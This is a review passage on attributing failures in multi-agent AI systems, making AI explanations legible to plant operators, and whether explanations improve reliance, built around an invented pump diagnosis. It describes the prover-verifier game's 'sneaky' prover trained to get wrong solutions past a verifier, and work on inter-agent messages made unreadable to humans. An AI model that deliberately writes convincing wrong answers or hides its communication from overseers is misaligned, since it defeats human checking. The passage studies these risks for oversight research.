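Recording inputs helped most in finding the step that caused a failure, but common logging defaults omit them. A plant that wants to attribute failures should turn on input recording before paying for a more sophisticated method. The figures come from an old model, so a current one with full logs might do considerably better.

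The figures above are for models that had the correct answer or the result of a software test. Without this information, accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the faulty step. In a plant, the right answer may be unknown until someone opens the pump. The benchmarks also contain only failed runs, whereas an engineer first has to discover that a run has failed.

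Replay raised step-level accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed agent-level accuracy. In each run, the software tested up to three suspected steps by changing the input at each one to steer the agent away from the error. It then checked only the next three steps, because many runs would have failed later anyway. This can show that a correction improves the next few steps, but not that it would have made the run succeed. Replay also relied on a model's guess at the corrected step. An engineer who knows pumps could supply a better correction. For P-101, the test could also run to the end, because only two steps follow the search.

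### What models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues tried to find the failing step in a log from the internal vectors of the model reading it. They used seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal vector at the last token of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the labelled failing steps from the rest. After rescaling, the probe gives a vector $x$ the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. They took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

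The probes identified the failing step much more often than the models' own answers did. On short runs, the probes were right in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 24% for the best of three ways of prompting the same models. On long runs, the ranges were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for the answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models often encode the failing step even when their answers don't identify it.

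They also tried to make the models use this information. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, concentrated on the failing step, while others strongly affected the answer. Their method, called grafting, took a vote among the first group and added the winning step to the signal of the second. It improved step-level accuracy for every model on both kinds of run, and needed no labels once the right heads were known. But it did not always help identify the agent. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long runs, grafting found the right agent in 32% of cases, compared with 64% when the model was asked about the agent first and then the step.

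This is good evidence that a wrong answer does not prove a model lacks the relevant information. The gap may be smaller than it looks, though, because the probes were trained on labelled failures of similar systems and could have picked up regularities such as where in a run errors tend to occur. The practical benefit is also limited to models whose weights are available. GPT-5.6 Terra found more failing steps than any probe on short runs by simply answering the question, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on long runs. For a plant that must keep its logs on its own machines and can run only a small model, a probe trained on the plant's past failures would be worth trying.

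### A verdict or a list of suspects

None of these results is good enough to justify an automatic statement such as "Root cause: retrieval agent, step 1". Even the best methods in the table disagree with the experts about the step in roughly half of the short runs and three-fifths of the long ones. An engineer who acted on every such statement would often repair the wrong thing, and could not tell from the wording which statements were wrong. Web questions and software repairs also differ from work on pumps, so accuracy in a plant could be lower still.

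Naming only the agent at fault works better. The highest rate was 82%, for Claude Opus 5 on long runs. That is 23 of 28 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. This may be enough to decide who should look at a failure first, if different people maintain different agents, but it is too low to settle which agent was at fault.

A short list of steps is more realistic. When Zhu, Wu and colleagues tuned StepFinder for this purpose, the labelled step was among its top three in 65% of short runs and 35% of long ones. The result for short runs is less impressive than it sounds, since three steps picked at random from a run of nine would include the labelled one a third of the time. In a log of a hundred steps, a list of three can greatly reduce the searching, but it misses the labelled step in most long runs. The engineer should therefore start with the list and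 be ready to look beyond it.

The engineer can then test each suspect with reruns, as with the shift note. If adding the suction pressure to the diagnosis agent's input changes the diagnosis to cavitation in 18 of 20 reruns, the system can report that result, which is true whichever convention the plant uses for the decisive error. The DCFA paper likewise recommends using its method to assist human analysis of failures, not replace it.

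Attribution can also be useful when its results are combined over many runs. Although the three basic methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o were often wrong about individual runs, all three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A plant with a few hundred failed runs could count the failures attributed to each agent to decide which one to improve first. Since serious equipment failures are rare, the counts would have to include test runs and minor errors.

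### Helping people find the fault

XAgen is a tool for people who have to search through a run themselves. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, first interviewed 12 practitioners at their company, including developers, researchers and two domain experts with little AI experience. Several wanted to know which agent was responsible for a success or failure. One developer said it was hard to tell whether an error came from an agent or from the ordinary code between two agents.

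The tool turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, which lights up step by step during the run. A language model judges whether each task's output meets the task's description and expected result, and a ring around the task shows its average score over past runs. Users can read the model's reasons, edit the agents' instructions and add comments, which the model takes into account in later evaluations.

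For P-101, this judge could easily approve every step. The retrieval agent was asked for documents about the vibration and found some, and the diagnosis agent was asked for a likely cause and named one. Each output meets its goal, but the error comes from what the goals left out. Only an engineer who already knew that the suction pressure mattered could correct this with a comment.

Eight people from the company tried XAgen on two workflows with built-in faults, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They also used raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, and rated XAgen higher on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and some said that the judge quickly pointed them to the responsible agent. The comment feature got the lowest ratings, perhaps because sessions lasted only 20 minutes. The study shows that people would like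 such a tool, but it did not measure whether they found faults faster or corrected them better, and it did not check the judge's verdicts.

### Comparing what agents say, assume and do

Many failures between agents begin with a wrong assumption about what another agent has done. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such assumptions visible by recording three things at each decision. The agent states its action and reasons before it acts. It also keeps a written profile of each of the other agents, which it updates as they act. Fixed rules and a separate language model then check both records against facts about the situation.

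The test used poker, where players must act on beliefs about each other and software can calculate reference figures, such as a hand's chance of winning. In the first round of betting, before any shared cards are on the table, the agents' stated reasons mostly matched their actions and these figures. In later rounds, more of the explanations contradicted the facts, gave implausible justifications or left out relevant beliefs. Changing the beliefs about opponents in an agent's profile affected its decisions.

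The paper calls an explanation faithful if it is consistent with the action and the reference figures. This is a weaker requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's, so the audit is better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. The auditing models also agreed more reliably on categories and rankings than on absolute scores. For failure attribution, this is a reason to ask a judge which agent is the most suspect rather than to score each agent out of 100.

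The agents in a plant cooperate rather than compete, but the same records could be useful there. Before recommending a stop, the planning agent for P-101 might have to list what it assumes the other agents have done, including that the diagnosis agent has considered the suction pressure. Ordinary software could check this list against the execution trace. If the trace did not support the assumption about suction pressure, the software could hold back the recommendation until someone had looked at the gauge. The error would be caught before it caused a failure, so nobody would have to decide which agent was responsible.

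## Legibility: accounts that an operator can follow

An account of a recommendation is legible if its intended reader, such as the operator of P-101, can follow and check it in the time available. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding version of this standard, in which the reader understands an output well enough to spot any error in it.

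Legibility is independent of faithfulness. A complete log records a run faithfully, but an operator reading 240 words a minute would need about 13 hours to read one of 250,000 tokens, roughly the size of the larger logs that Vineis and colleagues worked with. The sentence "All readings support bearing wear" takes two seconds to read, but it is false because no agent read the suction pressure. It is also hard to check because it doesn't name the readings. "Suction pressure is normal at 1.6 bar" would be just as false, but the operator could disprove it by looking at the gauge. A legible account can therefore be wrong, but its reader has a fair chance of finding out.

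### What a summary leaves out

Few operators can read a whole log, so somebody or something has to shorten it. Here are two invented summaries of the pump run:

- **Summary A:** "Vibration on P-101 is above its limit. The spectrum and a shift note point to bearing wear. Stop the pump within 12 hours."
- **Summary B:** "Probably a worn bearing on P-101, judging by the vibration and a shift note. The agents did not read the suction pressure. Stop within 12 hours."

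The two summaries are almost equally long, and neither contains a false statement. An operator who reads summary A will probably approve the stop and order a bearing, while summary B gives the operator a reason to look at the gauge first. Summary B has room to mention the missing reading because it leaves out the vibration limit, which the operator already knows from the alarm.

A language model asked to summarise the log would be more likely to write something like summary A, because a summary drawn only from the log's entries cannot mention a reading that nobody requested. Shortening also tends to remove doubt. The shift note read "probably the bearing again", but summary A leaves out the "probably" and presents the note as pointing to bearing wear.

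A sentence belongs in an explanation if it could change what the operator does. In the earlier cost example, 10% of recommendations were wrong and following a wrong one cost 20 units. If a quarter of the wrong ones came from a missing reading that the operator could check on a gauge, a sentence naming that reading would save up to 0.10 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5 units per case on average, less the effort of checking. A sentence that only confirms what the operator was about to do saves nothing, even if it is true. Summaries written to justify a recommendation will mostly contain such sentences.

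### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make the model's own text easier to check. In the best-known attempt, the prover-verifier game of 2024, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a much weaker model (the verifier) can judge. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used school mathematics problems with known answers.

Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if $z$ is a correct solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it. An ideal helpful prover $h$ and verifier would meet two conditions for every problem:

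$$\text{completeness:}\quad c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad c(x,s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s(x)) = 0$$

Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no "sneaky" prover $s$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Real models only approximate this, through repeated rounds of training:

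1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training material for the next round.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes another prover that was trained only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

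After training with the game, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could judge the model's solutions before training. However, the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this lost accuracy the legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 75, which is correct multiplication but an incorrect translation of the question. The contractors also got worse at spotting sneaky solutions over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

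The method needs a verifier of suitable size. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to read.

Unlike a mathematics problem, the alert for P-101 does not contain everything a reader needs to check the answer. An account could reason from the vibration to bearing wear without a faulty step, satisfy any verifier given only the same documents, and still be wrong if the documents lack an important reading. This kind of training could help an operator find a faulty step, but it would not help them notice that a reading is missing.

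A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to turn the finished solution into a form that is easy to check. Accuracy did not suffer and the solutions appeared more legible, but the paper leaves measuring the benefit to human readers for future work. The design would suit a plant, which could keep its best diagnostic model and add a translator for operators. However, the translator would have to stay faithful to the original solution, or it would be another source of summaries that read smoothly but are inaccurate.

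### Whether chains of thought are becoming unreadable

So far there is only weak evidence that reasoning models' chains of thought become as unintelligible as the solutions in the 2024 experiment, even though these models also learn from rewards for correct answers.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the most direct measurement. A language model scored chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). To test the scoring, the researchers spoiled some good examples, for instance by putting them into code or imitating an odd style that Schoen and colleagues had found in real chains of thought. Legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less, so the scoring detects gibberish.

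Five models, all now superseded, then answered difficult test questions:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and some chains of thought lost points for being repetitive or convoluted, but none scored below 2 out of 4.

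These results are reassuring about language but much less so about use in a plant. The scoring did not penalise length, so a text that takes an hour to read could get full marks. It included only correct answers, whereas an operator most needs to follow the reasoning when the diagnosis is wrong. Coverage is also narrower than an operator might assume. A chain of thought that leads from the shift note to "bearing wear" contains all the reasoning behind that answer, so it would score well without mentioning the suction pressure.

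Other work tests whether a reader can use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models and recorded how often the weaker models then found the right answer. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this test, so a model that is good at solving problems may still be poor at showing others how to solve them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer during training does not ensure that the steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside reader to the same answer. Neither result means that the text is gibberish, and a weaker model is only a stand-in for a person.

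Messages between agents may be at greater risk of becoming unreadable, because no person needs to read them for the pipeline to work. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a way of rewriting text for other models that deliberately gives up human readability. BabelTele scored as harder to read than both the original texts and ordinary summaries on the Dale-Chall formula, which rates English text partly by its share of difficult words. If the agents for P-101 exchanged messages this way, the execution trace would still be complete, but an auditor would need another model to translate it. A plant can avoid this by requiring plain language between agents and accepting any extra cost.

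### Layouts that help the reader

Even clear reasoning is tiring to read as one long block of text. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete branches, and Hippo pauses to prompt the user for information when the reasoning depends on something only they would know. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

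Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. They considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, and rated both versions from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Plain text | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
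| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in caution, where seven participants became more cautious with the tree and seven became less so. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the study could not test the most important question for a pump, which is whether the extra confidence was justified.

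Hippo also highlights the branches of reasoning that match each sentence of the answer. A separate model, GPT-4o, chooses these matches by comparing meanings, so, like citations, they may not show what influenced the answer. Editing the reasoning is more informative, because the model receives the changed version before it writes the answer. An engineer could delete the branch about the shift note and see whether the diagnosis changes.

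Letting users open details on demand also saves reading time. Hippo let users collapse branches, but nobody did so while the tree was growing and only three did afterwards. One participant suggested starting with the main topics and letting users expand them. Power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN Project also preferred to open an explanatory dashboard when they needed it. For P-101, the first layer could give the diagnosis, the second the vibration trend and the exact wording of the note, and the third the execution trace. The missing suction pressure should also go in the first layer, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to open the second.

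The project's guidebook also recommends stating how uncertain a prediction is, although users differed in how well they understood the shaded bands that the project's prototype used to show this. A count such as "16 of 20 runs named the bearing" may be easier to read. But it measures only how consistent the system is, and in the pump example those 16 runs are wrong.

Placing evidence beside each claim seems the most promising layout for the pump case. The power-plant operators mostly found it very helpful to see a signal next to its normal course, a comparison they otherwise had to make by hand. A display for P-101 could have a fixed row for each standard reading, including vibration, suction pressure, flow and motor current. Each row would show the value the agents used and the normal range. Ordinary software could leave the suction pressure row blank, so the operator would see the gap even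 if no language model had detected it.

### Chatbots and dashboards compared

An operator could also ask questions. The guidebook argues that explanation should be a continuing exchange, since one answer often prompts another question. Two studies from May 2026 used simulated factory data to compare how well people work with a chatbot and with a dashboard. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The studies measured how well people found and used data, not how well they understood an AI system's decision, but an operator checking a diagnosis has to find and use data in much the same way.

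*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), the smaller study, had 20 participants, mostly computer science students. Each did one look-up task and one problem-solving task with each interface. The chatbot was clearly faster in two of the four tasks and clearly more accurate in one. Only ten people used each interface on each task, so the other comparisons are largely inconclusive.

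The interviews are more informative. When asked which interface they would choose if speed mattered, 15 participants named the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When confidence mattered, 18 named the dashboard, none named the chatbot, and the other two chose both. Participants explained that the dashboard showed them the underlying values. Some repeated a question to the chatbot to see whether its answer stayed the same, which uses up some of the time saved. One participant said a dashboard is useful when you do not yet know what to ask. The operator of P-101 is in this position. A chatbot might report the suction pressure correctly, but the operator would first have to think of asking for it.

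For the larger study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one interface for three increasingly complex tasks and rated their mental workload after each one. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more pieces of information. The last column shows the difference in workload in the units of the statistical model, and a positive number means that the dashboard was more demanding.

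| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 s | 118 s | 1.74 |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 s | 181 s | 0.91 |
| Complex | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 s | 339 s | 0.78 |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the simple task. Overall accuracy was similar, at 75.6% for the chatbot and 73.0% for the dashboard, and the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot's accuracy advantage shrank from the simple task to the complex one, where the dashboard appeared slightly ahead, but by too little to be reliable. The chatbot's workload advantage also narrowed as tasks became more complex but remained well above zero in the results, although the paper's discussion says it disappeared. On the complex task, managers therefore found the chatbot less tiring but did no better with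 it, and an operator could easily mistake that ease for a sign that the answer is right.

Some of the chatbot's speed may also come from the experiment's design. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted in at least part of a task's wording, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the rest. An operator responding to an alarm would have no well-written question to paste. The low accuracy on the complex task should also be read with caution, since the researchers concede that other reasonable answers may have existed. The tasks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change from one to the next.

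The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing if they could first verify the chatbot's information with another analytical tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces, which seems sensible, although they did not test a combination. For example, a chatbot asked "What is the suction pressure on P-101?" could give the figure and open the trend for the last 24 hours next to it.

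### Explanations that fit how operators think

An account is also easier to follow if it matches the way its reader thinks about the equipment. The EXPLAIN guidebook observes that operators reason about causes, whereas common explanation methods rank inputs by importance, often based on correlations. A ranking for P-101 might put motor current first because it usually changes along with vibration. An operator would want to know what causes the vibration, for example how low inlet pressure leads to it step by step. If the account showed the latest reading beside each step, the operator could see which step, if any, does not hold.

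This advice is based on field studies and several rounds of prototypes that industrial users tried and commented on, rather than on controlled comparisons. These sources are good evidence of what operators ask for, but weaker evidence of what helps them decide. The users' comments are also mixed. In the power-plant evaluation, users rated the ranking of inputs most helpful because it could direct a field operator to the location of the problem. Correlations may be enough for deciding where to look, even if they do not explain what is wrong.

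Users also valued seeing similar past cases, especially those with logbook entries that suggested a solution. Another prototype drew the old trends over the current ones, which could be confusing. The developers added explanations in ordinary language only after the power-plant evaluation, so the belief that these would help had not yet been tested on users. This gap is notable because generative AI mostly produces ordinary language.

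### During the alarm and after the shift

Delays add up quickly during an alarm. In the larger of the two studies, managers using a chatbot needed 81 seconds for the simplest task, even with a clear question and no other alarms. The contractors in the prover-verifier experiment had 45 seconds to judge a solution to a school mathematics problem, and the style of the solution still affected how well they judged it. Neither figure comes from a control room, but both suggest that an operator will have little time for follow-up questions. The screen should therefore show the most important facts before the operator asks for them.

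For P-101, three short lines would be enough:

- "Stop within 12 hours. Probable cause: bearing wear."
- "Based on vibration and a shift note. Suction pressure not read."
- "Check the suction gauge before ordering a bearing."

These take about seven seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If a fault has no prepared check, the display could at least list the standard readings the agents did not use.

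The 12-hour limit also leaves time for a second look once the other alarms are under control. The operator can then open the trends, compare past cases and ask the chatbot questions. According to the guidebook, comparisons with history are most useful when time is not critical.

The chain of thought, the full execution trace and the results of reruns belong in a review after the shift, when an engineer can spend an hour on a single step. The review can also improve the display for later operators. If the engineer finds that the missing suction pressure reading changed the diagnosis, that reading should get a permanent row on the display for every pump of that type.

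## Reliance: whether explanations help people judge advice

A clear display is useful only if it helps operators make better decisions. The operator of P-101 can approve the stop and order a bearing, or wait and check. A good explanation would make the operator more likely to approve when the diagnosis is right and less likely when it is wrong. Most experiments on whether explanations have this effect have used students or paid online volunteers, and few have involved people who run equipment.

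### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only if they know which advice was wrong. Felt trust (what people say about a system in a questionnaire) and agreement (the share of its recommendations they accept) do not show whether people accept the right recommendations.

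In an invented example, a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. As in the earlier cost example, following wrong advice costs 20 units and ignoring right advice costs 5.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 56 | 400 |
| Explanation A | 90% | 90% | 74 | 400 |
| Explanation B | 75% | 30% | 74 | 220 |

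Explanation A makes operators agree with the advice more often, and probably trust it more, but they still can't tell right advice from wrong. A manager could get the same result by telling them to accept more of the advice. Operators make more correct decisions only because most of the advice is right, and the loss does not change. With explanation B, they make as many correct decisions as with A, but the loss is little more than half as large.

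A simple measure of the difference is

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{advice right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{advice wrong})$$

$D$ is 0 without an explanation, 0 with explanation A and 45 percentage points with explanation B. An explanation that raises acceptance of right and wrong advice equally leaves $D$ unchanged, so it does not help people judge the advice.

Trust and reliance can also differ in a single person. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. They planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people handled them in a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. People who accepted more of the false statements tended to skip the instructions and paste whole passages. Some of them hesitated and asked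 the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false statement. People who caught more of the false statements read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

These are correlations, and planning a trip is very different from running a pump. Still, a plant could check its own logs for similar signs, such as approvals by operators who never opened the trend behind a recommendation.

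### Chains of thought and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), reports the most direct recent test of language-model explanations. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each of five groups. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

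One group saw only the answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A second group also saw the model's chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it instead. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, which was an argument by a different model that the answer was correct. The last group saw reasons from the same model as the fourth group, both why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

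| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference ($D$) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

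The share of wrong answers accepted also follows from two figures that papers report more often, precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall $R$ is the share of right answers that participants accepted. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of wrong answers accepted is

$$\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the chain of thought, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for arguments on both sides. These differ slightly from the table because the paper's own figures disagree by about a point. On either calculation, the chain of thought changed acceptance of wrong answers by less than two points.

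In a study by Palod and colleagues, chains of thought raised participants' acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. The paper concludes that both kinds of explanation make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The chain-of-thought results do not support that conclusion, and the results for one-sided explanations fit it a little better.

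The paper also defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% in the group that saw the chain of thought. A footnote attributes the first group's high rate to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same limitation.

The significance tests do not settle the matter, because they compare every group with the one that saw arguments on both sides. None compares the chain of thought with the answer alone. Leaving aside ratings of helpfulness, two of the 12 comparisons were significant:

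- Participants judged more accurately with arguments on both sides than with the answer alone (p = 0.032).
- They accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017).

If none of the explanations made any difference, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one such result 46% of the time, and the paper reports no correction for multiple tests. Each group also had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. If all judgements were independent, the rise in accepted right answers with the chain of thought would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But they were not independent, because each person made several.

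So the study is better evidence that a chain of thought helps people recognise right answers than that it misleads them about wrong ones, although it establishes neither. It still gives a plant reason to worry, because participants who read the full chain of thought accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

If we take the results at face value, the chain of thought and the arguments on both sides were equally good overall but suited to different systems. With the chain of thought, participants accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong recommendations than they did with arguments on both sides. At the costs used above, the chain of thought would be the better choice if more than about 80% of the recommendations were right, and arguments on both sides if fewer were. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate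 system.

The participants' own ratings of the explanations were unreliable. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the chains of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations without seeing how the first model reached its answer, so participants were rating how plausible the explanations seemed.

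Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Most of the answers that came with unhelpful chains of thought were wrong, so a muddled one may have served as a warning. A plant that chose its explanations by how helpful operators found them could end up with the kind that led people to accept the most errors.

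### Which errors readers notice

To catch a bad recommendation, people often have to notice that something is wrong with the reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 online participants. Each participant saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, followed by a model's chain of thought and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some chains of thought intact and planted one error in each of the others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

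| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission of an important step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Participants falsely reported an error in intact chains 15.5% of the time. They reported an error only 24 percentage points more often when the chain had an omission, compared with 51 points for an invention and 54 for a contradiction.

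An explanation for P-101 could contain any of these errors. "Suction pressure is normal at 1.6 bar" would be an invention. Leaving out suction pressure would be an omission, which is the error readers are least likely to notice and the one that matters in the pump case. Participants in the experiment had the picture in front of them, but the operator may not be able to see the gauge.

People who noticed an error trusted the system much less than those who missed it (1.99 on average, against 3.12), although Park and colleagues describe trust as decoupled from scrutiny. Among those who missed the error, trust was about the same as for intact explanations. Some of the gap may exist because people who already distrust AI are probably quicker to report errors. Even so, most people seem to respond sensibly when they notice an error, and the difficulty is in noticing it.

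The researchers also tested tone by rewriting the explanations with hedging words such as "might" or confident words such as "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include the intact explanations, because their average is well below the average for the three kinds of error, so part of the fall could be a drop in false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for omissions, which is another reason for summaries to keep words such as "probably".

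Software could look for omissions instead, but language models had the same weakness. Six models that could read the pictures detected between 30% and 68% of the omissions, but at least 70% of the contradictions. With a general request, one model found 31% of omissions. When the prompt asked specifically about missing premises, it found 90% but also objected to half of the intact explanations. For a pump, the fixed rows of standard readings suggested earlier would be cheaper and raise fewer false alarms.

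Moral judgements are an imperfect test, as the paper acknowledges, because readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention rather than an error. An engineer is less likely to think that about a missing pressure reading, but may not notice that it is missing.

### Explanations with the evidence beside them

In the experiments so far, participants had little to go on besides the explanation. *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), gave its participants the sources as well. A language model judged whether eight public claims were true, such as that a windmill can never produce as much energy as went into building it. Four of its verdicts were wrong. The 208 online participants could open two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

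All participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another group read an explanation of the uncertainty. Both kinds of explanation quoted the parts of the evidence that had supposedly mattered most.

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
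| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but the data are still consistent with an increase of up to about 12 points with the verdict explanation. The explanations also did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The difference between how often people used right verdicts and how often they used wrong ones was 37 to 39 points in every group.

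That difference is much larger than the 6 to 21 points in the study of science problems, but the evidence may not be the reason. The tasks were different, and calling for more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong. Every group could also open the documents, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect.

Participants' behavior and comments are more informative. They named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. Several wrote that a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had alerted them to an error. In early trials, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a time limit to the final version and asked about the AI's verdict instead of the claim.

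Participants also seem to have used the explanations in place of some of their own checking. Of those who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with just over half of those who had one. Checking less did no visible harm in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents. An explanation that only sounds well founded might reduce checking just as much.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess which documents were reliable from their format and statistics. Some took numbers as a sign of quality. An operator could likewise trust an unsupported "bearing wear, 87%" because it includes a number.

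### Why cheaper checking might help

Much of this pattern could arise because an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the advice easier to check. Fok and Weld argue for this hypothesis in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), where they observe that people who receive explanations rarely do better than the AI or the person alone.

The idea can be put as a comparison of costs. Let $e$ be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $C_w$ the cost of following wrong advice and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

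$$e\,q\,C_w > k$$

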